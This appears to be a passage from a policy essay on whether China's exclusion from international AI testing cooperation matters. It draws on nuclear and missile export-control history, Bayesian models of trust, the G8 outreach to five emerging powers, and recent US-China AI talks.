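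Outside experts mostly saw the agreements as a modest start. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but AI's value to them in global competition made it hard to "take aggressive action together". Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

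### From warnings to testing methods

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent described a wider agenda for the dialogue, including how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that the governments also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing models.

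If the exchange goes ahead, the United States will discuss testing with China, the subject that Britain kept for a closed session in 2023. The change may be smaller than it looks, because "best practices" could mean general advice of the kind the Network has already put online, and the plan does not commit either government to test a model with the other. On 17 November the talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

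Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump opposed global rules but was willing to accept some kind of understanding with China, and told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

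Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the same interview he spoke only of "major" military operations. The difference is large because armed forces could keep the narrower promise and still use AI to choose individual targets without human involvement. The wider promise would go well beyond the understanding on nuclear weapons that Xi reached with Biden.

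The United States was again discussing AI risk with China while trying to limit China's ability to build the technology. Three days before the meeting, it had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. It had also tightened chip controls two weeks before Bletchley. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

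### Whether bilateral talks make up for absence from the Network

A direct line to Washington is probably more useful to China for urgent warnings than a seat in the Network. The Network publishes guidance months after its members discuss it, and its mission statement contains no plan for emergency alerts. Two governments may also tell each other about an accident that neither would want to describe to nine others. China negotiates with the United States as an equal party, but it would be one of eleven members in the Network.

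The talks are a poor substitute for technical work. Even if the planned exchange on testing takes place, officials who meet a few times a year will learn less than testers who run an exercise together and compare their results in detail. American officials would also have a good reason to leave out the more powerful elicitation techniques, so they might offer China little that it could not already download.

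The weakness in technical work could also make the warnings less useful. Suppose the two governments agree to report any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. American testers might spend weeks drawing out a model's abilities and find that it can carry out such an attack. Chinese testers might give a similar model a short test, find nothing and send no warning, although both sides had acted honestly. An alert channel needs some common way of deciding what is dangerous, and governments are doing most of the work to develop one through the Network. Chinese testers could adopt the published methods by themselves, but the United States would not know whether they had.

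Bilateral talks also depend heavily on the two leaders. The Geneva dialogue never held a second round, and the new dialogue belongs to a trade process that a tariff dispute could halt. However, trade officials meet often, and held their eighth round in September, so they have regular chances to discuss AI. The Network, by contrast, has already survived a change of American president, though it acquired a new name and a more openly political American purpose.

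Finally, the channel connects China with only one of the Network's ten members. If a British or Japanese laboratory loses control of a model, no US-China agreement obliges anyone to tell China, and a Chinese warning would reach Britain or Japan only if the United States passed it on. The Network could reduce this gap without admitting China. It already discusses open questions with companies and civil society groups, and could invite Chinese testers to the same sessions while keeping its members' unpublished results private.

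## Asking outsiders to follow the rules in arms control

If the International Network's methods become the usual way to test AI, China will be a rule-taker, expected to follow methods that others drafted. The rule-taker problem is whether a state in that position complies. China has faced the same demand over nuclear tests and over missile and nuclear exports, so there are decades of evidence on how it responded. That evidence is hard to interpret because a state that breaks a rule written by others might also have broken one it helped write.

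### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. By then the United States had carried out 331 atmospheric tests and the Soviet Union 221, according to the National Security Archive's annotated collection of declassified documents, *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). France had carried out only a few tests and China none.

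Before the signing, China warned Moscow that it would not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty meant to stop it from making atomic weapons. On 31 July it called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons and a conference of heads of government, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. That day, the Chinese government's *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly and pointed out that the United States had since carried out several dozen underground tests.

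The complaint was partly justified, since the three powers had given up atmospheric tests only after learning a great deal from them. But the treaty did not make it impossible for a newcomer to build a bomb. An American intelligence committee concluded in 1964 that neither cost nor geology would prevent a new nuclear power from testing underground.

President Lyndon Johnson called on China to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In June 1966 China said it would not join under any circumstances, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*.

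France also refused to join the treaty, although Washington considered offering it nuclear assistance in return. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records describes how the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that France should join after the treaty was concluded. President John F. Kennedy then prepared a letter to President Charles de Gaulle that mentioned the possibility of such assistance. Kennedy and his advisers chose to keep the wording vague, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had objected in his *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* that such an offer would look like a retreat from the US policy of discouraging independent nuclear forces. De Gaulle rejected the treaty at a press conference soon afterwards.

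France stopped atmospheric testing in 1974. By then it faced protests from Pacific governments, campaigns by Greenpeace and a ruling by the International Court of Justice in a case brought by Australia and New Zealand. China held its last atmospheric test on 16 October 1980. When the United States complained in 1976 about fallout from a Chinese test, a Chinese diplomat replied that the United States had "no credentials" to raise the question. A Chinese official told the American embassy that China needed atmospheric tests until it could test underground, and that American help would let it stop sooner.

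The United States had given France help of this kind. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford approved assistance to make French underground tests safer and to discourage a return to atmospheric ones.

China's exclusion from the drafting probably had little effect on its decision to test. Its foreign minister had said in 1958 that China would make atomic bombs, and the American intelligence committee thought that any country seeking such weapons had to carry out at least one test. If China had taken part in the negotiations, it could have asked for help with underground testing in exchange for signing, which might have ended its atmospheric tests earlier. But it seems very unlikely that the United States would have agreed to this in 1963, when officials were reluctant to make the same kind of offer to France, an ally.

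China helped negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also bans underground tests. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, China took part throughout the negotiations and was the second country to sign, after the United States, when the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. This seems to support giving states a part in the drafting. However, China had finished its last series of tests two months earlier, and France, which also signed, had finished its own in January. Both may have signed because they no longer needed to test. China, like the United States, has not ratified the treaty.

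The countries that drafted the 1963 treaty did not always comply with it. Underground tests sometimes released radioactive material that crossed borders, which the treaty prohibited. The Soviet Union interpreted "radioactive debris" as particles only, while the United States included gases. In December 1971 an American official counted six Soviet leaks in the previous year, and said that a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise them benefited both countries.

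### China and the missile export rules

The G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. Its members follow voluntary guidelines to coordinate their export controls, especially on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The 500-kilogram figure came from intelligence estimates of how light a country's first nuclear weapons could be. China had no part in writing the guidelines. In 1988 it supplied 36 DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia, according to Lincy's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”* (2021). The DF-3 could fly much farther than 300 kilometres.

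Chen (1994), in *The Need for a Greater Chinese Role in Missile Non-Proliferation Issues*, blamed much of the later conflict on China's exclusion. The main example was the M-11, a missile that the United States accused China of selling to Pakistan in parts. China argued that the missile's range, reportedly 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload, was below the limit. The United States replied that it would fly more than 300 kilometres with a payload of only 500 kilograms. Chen thought the governments could have settled such questions in the 1980s if China had been included in the talks.

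The test ban gives some reason to doubt this, because the Americans and Soviets negotiated it together and still disagreed about what counted as debris. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, objected for a different reason, arguing that China worried less than the United States about the spread of missiles and more about advanced combat aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. China had a weak air force and made money from selling missiles. It also took part in talks on conventional arms sales among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but was unwilling to include limits on missile transfers. It walked out after the United States decided to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

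Wolfsthal is more convincing than Chen on what China wanted, but Chen could be partly right even if Wolfsthal's account is correct. If China cared most about aircraft, taking part in the drafting would have given it a chance to trade limits on missiles for limits on aircraft. Wolfsthal proposed a similar bargain, although he doubted that Western governments would have accepted limits on aircraft in the 1980s.

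China made a series of promises about missile exports, usually in exchange for U.S. concessions. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the two countries' 1994 joint statement. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) describes a later exchange.

| Date | What China promised | What the United States did in return | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
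| Nov 1991 and Feb 1992 | To follow the MTCR guidelines, first orally and then in writing | Lifted its sanctions of June 1991 | New sanctions in August 1993 over M-11 parts for Pakistan, which China denied supplying |
| Oct 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km | Lifted the 1993 sanctions | Few exports of whole missiles, but continued exports of parts and technology |
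| Nov 2000 | Not to help other states develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | Resumed processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, and waived sanctions for past transfers | Further American sanctions on Chinese companies |

China accepted the American way of measuring a missile's range when it agreed to the words "inherently capable" in the 1994 statement. But Wolfsthal noted that no Chinese official would say whether the M-11 was covered.

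### The refusal of 2004

By 2004 China had done much to qualify for membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In August 2002 it issued missile export rules with a control list almost identical to the MTCR's, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*. In May 2004 it announced fines on two companies for breaking missile export rules, the first time it had made such penalties public, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It applied for membership that July.

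The MTCR's 34 members met in Seoul in October 2004 and could not reach the consensus needed to admit China. An American official said of the Chinese, "They're not there yet," according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). In the weeks before the meeting, the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one specifically for missile proliferation. Ten other countries also failed to gain entry. In 2005 the members did not consider China's application. British and Russian officials were more willing than the Americans to acknowledge China's progress, but all the members agreed it needed to do much more. The application was still under review when NTI last updated its *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* page in 2026.

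China's export record shows no clear break after the refusal. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021) finds that China seldom exported whole ballistic missile systems, and mostly before 1994. Most known or alleged direct transfers since then have stayed within the MTCR's formal limits. Some Chinese manufacturers seem to have designed products around those limits. The BP-12A, for example, which Qatar paraded in 2017, has a range of 280 kilometres and carries 480 kilograms. A possible large exception is China's reported sale of DF-21 missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2007, but that report is hard to verify.

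Parts and technology left China both before and after 2004, but Lincy describes a shift in suppliers from state-owned companies to nominally private companies and individuals, whom the Chinese government at least tolerated. The Congressional Research Service's *China: Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2026) cites official American reports that Beijing has stopped transferring complete missile systems. But it also quotes a State Department report of April 2026, according to which "entities in China" are Iran's primary source of various goods for its ballistic missile programme. Much of this evidence comes from American officials, and China has disputed many of their accusations.

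The refusal seems to have affected Chinese attitudes more than exports. Bondaz and colleagues write that the refusal increased cynicism about the MTCR. In 2012 Ren Yuanzhe of China Foreign Affairs University wrote that the regime mainly served Western countries, especially the United States. Yet many Chinese academics argued between 2006 and 2013 for stronger export controls at home, so resentment of the regime did not stop people from supporting its aims.

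Before the Seoul meeting, the Arms Control Association argued in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that admitting China would prevent backsliding. Members would also have gained regular contact with Chinese export officials. Membership may not have stopped the trade in parts, because China's laws were already close to the MTCR's and the association found that enforcement was the weakest part of China's system. At Dandong, on the North Korean border, customs officers lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers.

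China has also stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, although it helped to discuss the draft. The code asks states to be open about their missile programmes and to give notice of launches. China said that the discussions had not resolved some of its concerns. Bondaz and colleagues attribute its absence largely to secrecy about its own missiles and a wish to avoid limits on developing them. China has nevertheless agreed to notify Russia of some launches. Their agreement took effect in 2010, and the two countries renewed it ten years later. China was evidently willing to give some notice when it could negotiate the terms with one other government.

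Outsiders can also create pressure to loosen the rules. Chinese state companies sell armed drones, some of them at or near the size that the MTCR restricts most tightly, according to Lincy. Since 2017, the United States has proposed relaxing the guidelines for certain drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that supporters of the change cite competition from foreign manufacturers.

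### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then took a leading part in bringing together the main exporters of nuclear technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, held the first meeting of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in London in 1975.

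French diplomats had warned that restricting exports to certain countries put the suppliers on "dangerous ground" politically. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology, and many developing countries complained that a few suppliers meeting in private had added conditions of their own. China long criticised the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and similar groups as cartels that preserved the West's technological lead. Even so, buyers who disliked the NSG's guidelines had few other suppliers, and *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes the guidelines as the global standard for nuclear export control.

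China was once the kind of supplier the group had hoped to restrain. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that China had exported nuclear materials without international safeguards since 1981, mainly to earn hard currency. China also gave Pakistan a complete nuclear weapon design, according to Lincy. In 1994 and 1995, a Chinese state company sent 5,000 ring magnets, used in uranium enrichment, to a Pakistani weapons laboratory.

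China changed many of these policies before it joined the NSG. It joined the NPT in 1992, promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards, and tightened its export rules in 1997. American law required such changes before the United States could carry out its 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with China. In January 1998, President Bill Clinton reported to Congress that China had made "substantial strides". Medeiros (2002) concludes in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* that American incentives and penalties played a significant part. They worked better on nuclear exports than on missiles, partly because China accepted some of the underlying principles more fully than others.

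Kerr and Boese reported in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that China applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) on 26 January 2004. The members admitted it in May. China had already agreed to build two power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. The NSG's guidelines prohibit such sales to a country that does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, but in 2010 China announced two more reactors at Chashma, arguing that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. It later agreed to build two reactors in Karachi and a fifth at Chashma. The United States considers only the first two at Chashma consistent with China's commitments.

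So China has arguably broken the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which admitted it, more openly than it has broken the main missile limit of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which refused it. This does not mean membership made China less compliant, because China would probably have sold reactors to Pakistan, a close partner, from outside the NSG as well. But the case suggests that membership does little to restrain a state with a strong reason to make an exception.

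### How India and China came to exclude each other

The United States soon sought an exception too. In July 2005 it agreed to give India civilian nuclear assistance, although India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme, place them under safeguards, and align its export lists with those of the NSG and the MTCR. The Arms Control Association warned that the United States would have to convince China and other NSG members that India was a special case. The NSG granted India an exemption in September 2008. China raised doubts late in the talks but did not block it.

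The Nuclear Suppliers Group's restrictions had not persuaded India to give up nuclear weapons, and it tested them again in 1998. They did mean that the United States could offer India relief from them in 2005. Washington's interest in a partnership with India probably explains the exemption better than India's concessions do. Pakistan received no such exemption, and China could now point out that the United States also made exceptions for its friends.

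India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in May 2016. At a meeting in Seoul the next month, China led the opposition, insisting that new members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or that the group should first agree on criteria for all states outside it. Some other members also had reservations, and India did not get in. China's argument was consistent with the group's purpose of supporting the treaty, but it also suited Pakistan, which had applied at about the same time. China itself had stayed out of the NPT until 1992 and had denounced groups like the NSG as cartels, but once it joined the NSG, it could veto new applicants.

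India joined the MTCR that same June. Because that group also admits members by consensus, India can block China there, just as China can block India in the NSG. Admitting states one at a time may therefore let each new member exclude a rival that is still waiting to join.

### What carries over to AI

States that are behind have reason to distrust rules written by those ahead. China's complaint about nuclear testing in 1964 resembles Wu Zhaohui's claim at Bletchley that every nation had a right to develop AI. But a common way of testing models would restrict China much less than the test ban, because it would not stop anyone from developing AI. It is more like an export control list. China copied such lists readily, and its foreign ministry says in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) that China "borrowed" the MTCR's guidelines and annex for its own regulations. It was less strict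 in applying them, often taking a narrow view of whether a civilian item might have a military use. China could likewise adopt the International Network's methods in its regulations and let developers satisfy them with a few easy tests.

The comparison is weaker on which states are outside. The Soviet Union, then America's main rival, helped write the test ban and found the NSG, and both arrangements first asked less advanced states to follow their rules. The International Network leaves out China, America's main rival today. The MTCR's position on China is a closer parallel, although China is a far more important developer of AI today than it was of missiles in 1987.

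Outsiders can also supply AI more easily than nuclear technology. Few countries can build a reactor, and a buyer needs years of help from the seller. A developer that publishes a model's weights supplies everyone who can run the model, and governments cannot use export rules to retrieve the copies. One country outside an agreement could therefore undo much of the agreement's effect. Export controls on advanced chips are more like the NSG's rules, because few companies can make the chips and buyers need physical deliveries.

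Private companies matter more in AI than they did in nuclear testing. Governments carried out all the tests that the 1963 treaty was meant to stop, so they could stop testing themselves, but private companies build most frontier models. The missile trade shows how much the control of private companies can depend on enforcement by their own government. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that Beijing had not devoted enough effort to stopping private missile exporters, and that after twenty years this "becomes a choice". But companies also have commercial reasons to accept foreign rules. NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer, offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions it had imposed in December 2004, though the United States rejected the offer. Chinese AI companies that want customers abroad might make similar offers, and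 at least one has already joined the voluntary commitments made at Seoul.

Compliance with AI testing rules would be much harder to check than compliance with the nuclear test ban. The United States could detect atmospheric tests from other continents, and in 1965 it agreed to help Britain build more monitoring stations in countries from Pakistan to Fiji. China could reject the test ban but could not test in the atmosphere secretly. Nobody can detect from abroad that an AI developer has skipped a safety test, and by the time foreign testers can examine a model, others can use it too. A government outside the International Network could therefore break a testing rule without anyone noticing.

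## What being left out does to trust

Foreign governments can hardly check whether a developer has tested a model properly, so an agreement on testing depends on how much they trust one another. Partial participation could raise or lower that trust. A rival invited to half of a summit might conclude from the invitation that the host is willing to cooperate, or conclude from its exclusion from the other half that the host wants to hold it back.

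### How a gesture can build trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as one state's belief that another would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Even a state that wants to cooperate needs a minimum level of trust before it takes the risk. In a simple model, the state gains G if both sides cooperate, loses L if the other side exploits it, and gains nothing by staying out. If t is the probability that the other side will cooperate, the state should cooperate when tG > (1 − t)L. When L is one and a half times G, t has to be above 60 per cent.

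A friendly speech does little to raise trust, because a government planning to break its word would make the same speech. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that a risky gesture can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Kydd applies this to the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of steps to disengage from Europe, often without asking for anything in return. The steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers, because a leader who still hoped to expand would have been foolish to take them.

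The gesture also can't be too risky, because a well-meaning state won't do something that would ruin it if the other side turned out to be hostile. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, which describes laboratory experiments based on Kydd's model, reports strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. It is harder to say how large these effects are between real governments.

Players in Kydd's models either cooperate or don't, and a partial invitation falls between the two. The invited state has to work out what kind of host would offer one.

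### What a guest can learn from a partial invitation

Suppose a guest thinks a host is equally likely to be acting in good faith or to be hostile, meaning that the host wants to hold the guest back. The guest expects a host acting in good faith to send no invitation 10 per cent of the time, a partial one 40 per cent and a full one 50 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the guest's new estimate. If p is its earlier estimate that the host is acting in good faith, a is the probability that such a host would send this invitation, and h is the probability that a hostile one would, the new estimate is

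pa / (pa + (1 − p)h).

If a hostile host would send a partial invitation 20 per cent of the time, and any other host 10 per cent of the time, then receiving one raises the guest's estimate of the chance that the host is hostile from 50 per cent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67 per cent. The table gives the results for three views of what a hostile host would do. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the guest thinks a hostile host would do (no invitation / partial / full) | Estimate of good faith after no invitation | After a partial invitation | After a full invitation |
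|---|---|---|---|
| Usually leave the guest out (75% / 20% / 5%) | 12% | 67% | 91% |
| Send partial invitations as often as a well-meaning host (55% / 40% / 5%) | 15% | 50% | 91% |
| Usually send a partial invitation (15% / 80% / 5%) | 40% | 33% | 91% |

The same partial invitation raises trust in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third. In the third row, it lowers trust more than no invitation would, because the guest sees partial invitations as a typical trick of hostile hosts.

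After Bletchley, a Chinese official could have argued that either the first or the third row applied. Inviting China hurt Rishi Sunak politically, and objections from allies and his own party gave him an easy excuse to leave it out. But China's signature made the summit look more important, and Britain got it without letting China into the testing session, as a host that wanted only the signature would have done.

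It might have helped if Britain had told China that it was keeping the testing session small, but ministers never offered that explanation. China could have checked it against the guest list, since the session also left out 17 other countries that had agreed to the declaration. If the explanation had convinced China that a well-meaning host would send a partial invitation 80 per cent of the time, China's estimate in the third row would have stayed at 50 per cent.

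The guest's earlier opinion of the host also matters. If the guest had initially thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the host was acting in good faith, the partial invitation in the first row would have raised its estimate to 18 per cent.

### The G8 and five emerging powers

The closest precedent comes from the G8, a group of seven rich democracies and Russia. From 2005, its hosts invited Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa to part of the annual summit. That year, at Gleneagles in Scotland, the five attended a short working dinner at what *Think big!* (Leininger 2009) calls the G8's "side table". Britain also revived an informal dialogue with them and several other countries on energy and global warming, according to the G8 Research Group, an academic group that follows the summits.

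The G8 wanted developing countries to do more to cut their emissions. According to Global Issues' *G8* (2009), the five promised in a joint declaration to fight climate change but refused binding commitments. They argued that rich countries, which had higher emissions per person, had to accept mandatory cuts, and that poorer countries should receive clean technology in return for any steps they took.

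In the early years, the G8 leaders at least released joint statements with the five, in 2005 and 2006, according to Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*.

The trouble came in June 2007 at a three-day summit in Heiligendamm, Germany, which the five were due to join on the last day. Embassy of India's *Media briefing by Foreign Secretary Mr. Shivshankar Menon on Prime Minister's visit* (2007) describes a planned two-hour session on the world economy, climate change, energy and other subjects, followed by a working lunch that some African leaders would join. Menon expected climate change to dominate the summit.

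The G8's communiqué launched a new dialogue with the five leaders, but the G8 published it before they arrived. Diplomats told Williamson that the leaders supported the dialogue but took the timing as a snub (*Emerging powers flex muscles to push for more influence on G8*, 2007). India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, said the five had come "not as petitioners but as partners". He complained that the G8 had asked for their help on issues such as climate change but had not taken them seriously on broader questions of global governance. *India not to attend G8-G5 unless it have a say* (Oneindia, 2007) reports that he wanted the five to meet the G8 in future before its members met among themselves.

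Singh may also have been annoyed that the G8's declaration mentioned India's nuclear programme, though Oneindia was unsure whether that explained his tone. The Khaleej Times column *From G-8 to G-5* pointed out that India's establishment had been euphoric about its first invitation, in 2003, although nobody had consulted India beforehand then either. By 2007 India seems to have expected more from a well-meaning host. In the worked example, this higher expectation would lower a, the probability that such a host would send only a partial invitation, so the guest would think worse of the host even if the treatment hadn't changed.

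*Beyond Heiligendamm* (Gnath 2007) gives two main reasons why the G8 did not admit the five. A small, informal group could compromise more easily, and its members were committed to democracy and individual liberty. China's political system therefore ruled it out for the near future. But Gnath thought India and Brazil, whose political values were closer to the G8's, would probably not get in before China did, and Russia was already a member even though its expected reforms had stalled. When members apply their stated criterion this unevenly, a state invited only as a guest has reason to look for another motive.

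### The Heiligendamm dialogue and the move to the G20

The new dialogue ran for two years and covered investment, innovation, energy and development. Its working groups could discuss these subjects but not negotiate, and the G8 ruled out using the dialogue as a step towards admitting the five.

The dialogue began badly. The G8 had asked the OECD to support the talks, and some of the five did not want close ties with a body they saw as a rich nations' club. German officials assured them that the OECD would have only a "technical role", but its secretary general, Angel Gurría, told Williamson that the dialogue and the OECD's own approaches to these countries were "really intertwined". Brazil had said before the summit that it wanted to keep the two apart.

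In July 2009 the leaders of all 13 countries said they had "built common understanding and trust" and extended the dialogue for two years "on an equal footing", according to G7 Research Group's *Joint Statement* (2009). The agreements were modest. "The World and Japan" Database's *Concluding Report of the Heiligendamm Process* (2009) records, for example, that the participants worked out principles for joint aid projects, in which a rich country and an emerging one help a third. On more contentious subjects, such as how far investment treaties should limit governments, they agreed mainly to keep talking.

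Leininger found that regular informal meetings helped officials from the two groups get to know one another and gave each side a better idea of what to expect from the other. Her study grew out of advice to a ministry in Germany, which had started the dialogue, so she was perhaps inclined to see its merits. But she also found that the dialogue had caused tension within the G8, where Britain and France favoured enlargement and the United States and Japan opposed it, and had helped turn the five guests into a coalition, which called itself the G5.

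When the G8 met at L'Aquila in Italy that July, the G5 held its own summit on the first day and joined the G8 on the second. Singh had asked the G8 not to meet first, but it still did. The five issued separate declarations on politics and trade, and according to Inter Press Service's *G8* (2009), their summit had strengthened their plans to work together against "established forms of dominance". They called their session with the G8 leaders their "outreach" summit, using the G8's own word for its invitations to them. A month earlier, Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, had said that the G8 was "over as a political decision group", according to MercoPress' *Brazil considers G8 is no longer a valid political decision group* (2009).

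In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, which included all five as full members, declared it the "premier forum" for their economic cooperation, as Reuters' *Analyst view* (2009) reported. President George W. Bush had called the G20 leaders together in November 2008 because the G8 could not handle the financial crisis alone, so resentment of the G8 was probably not the main cause of the shift to the G20. An article in E-International Relations gives the Heiligendamm dialogue some credit for the shift, because closer contact with the G8 made it easier for the five to support the G20.

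Partial participation therefore seems to have improved relations between officials while annoying their leaders. The five still kept attending, and they used the meetings to organise among themselves.

China would find it harder to repeat this in AI. It had four partners at the G8 with a similar complaint, whereas most of the other countries left out of the testing session at Bletchley were far from building frontier AI, and many were friendly with the host. The G8 could also share its status without giving away anything dangerous, so its members had little to fear from the G20 once they needed the five countries' help. A government that worries about leaks from model testing can't solve the problem by admitting more countries.

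### Chinese reactions to Bletchley

There is very little public evidence of how Bletchley affected Chinese trust. The sharpest complaints, such as Qin An's remark about a "small circle" of American allies, appeared in the state press before Britain had confirmed China's invitation, so they can't show how anyone in Beijing felt after the summit. They may have been an attempt to get China a better place at it.

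China's general position also predates the summit. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said all countries should be able to take part in governing AI and that "no country should be left behind". This would apply to a closed testing session, although the passage does not mention one. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes the passage in a collection of public statements from both countries.

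Chinese officials said little about the arrangements afterwards, though the science ministry pointed out that Wu Zhaohui had also attended on the second day. The ministry may have minded his apparent exclusion, or it may only have been correcting the record. China then sent a delegation to the Seoul summit and held talks on AI with the United States in Geneva, so any loss of trust was not enough to keep it away. Its participation is weak evidence of goodwill, because governments often attend meetings with states they distrust.

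These statements are all public, and officials choose public statements for their effect. To find out whether Bletchley changed Chinese trust, a researcher would need something like private interviews with the same officials before and after the summit.

### Chip controls as a rival explanation

Even if Chinese trust fell in late 2023, the cause may have been the chip controls that the United States had tightened two weeks before Bletchley, rather than the closed session. The controls harm China directly, and because they also reduce American companies' sales, they are a much clearer signal than exclusion from one session.

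Suppose that, in the worked example, a partial invitation has raised the guest's estimate of good faith from 50 to 67 per cent. The guest then learns of export controls that it thinks a hostile government is four times as likely to impose as a well-meaning one. Its estimate falls to 33 per cent, which is lower than before the invitation.

Chinese officials' complaints also point to the chips. They objected to American technology restrictions at the Geneva talks, and perhaps alluded to them at Bletchley. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in September, describes how each government blamed the other shortly before their presidents met in Washington. The United States accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. China accused the United States of suppressing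 Chinese companies to build a monopoly. The report quotes no Chinese complaint about places at summits.

Beijing responded critically to an offer of cooperation that came with restrictions. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should keep its chip controls. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times wrote that his proposals were "packed with containment provisions". Amodei does not speak for a government, but the newspaper clearly focused more on the restrictions than on the offer.

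Seating may still have affected trust. A government may complain about chips because it hopes to get some, and keep quiet about a seat because complaining would draw attention to the slight. That did not stop Singh from complaining in 2007, but it may have stopped Chinese officials. Britain planned the Bletchley summit and the United States imposed the chip controls, so China might have come to trust each of them less for separate reasons. Or it might have treated them as one bloc, as Qin's remark about a small circle implies, and seen the closed session as part of the same policy as the controls.

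Chip controls are still the more convincing explanation for most of the distrust. A better test would be how much China trusts countries that take part in closed testing but have no advanced chips to withhold, such as Kenya, a member of the International Network. If China trusts Kenya's intentions on AI as much as those of similar countries outside the Network, China's absence from the Network has probably done little damage to trust by itself.

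### Unofficial dialogues

Chinese and American experts have also continued to discuss AI in Track II dialogues. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it rests on "mutual interest" because the two governments do not trust each other. Both fear that AI could lead them into a war neither intends, and that terrorists or criminals could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

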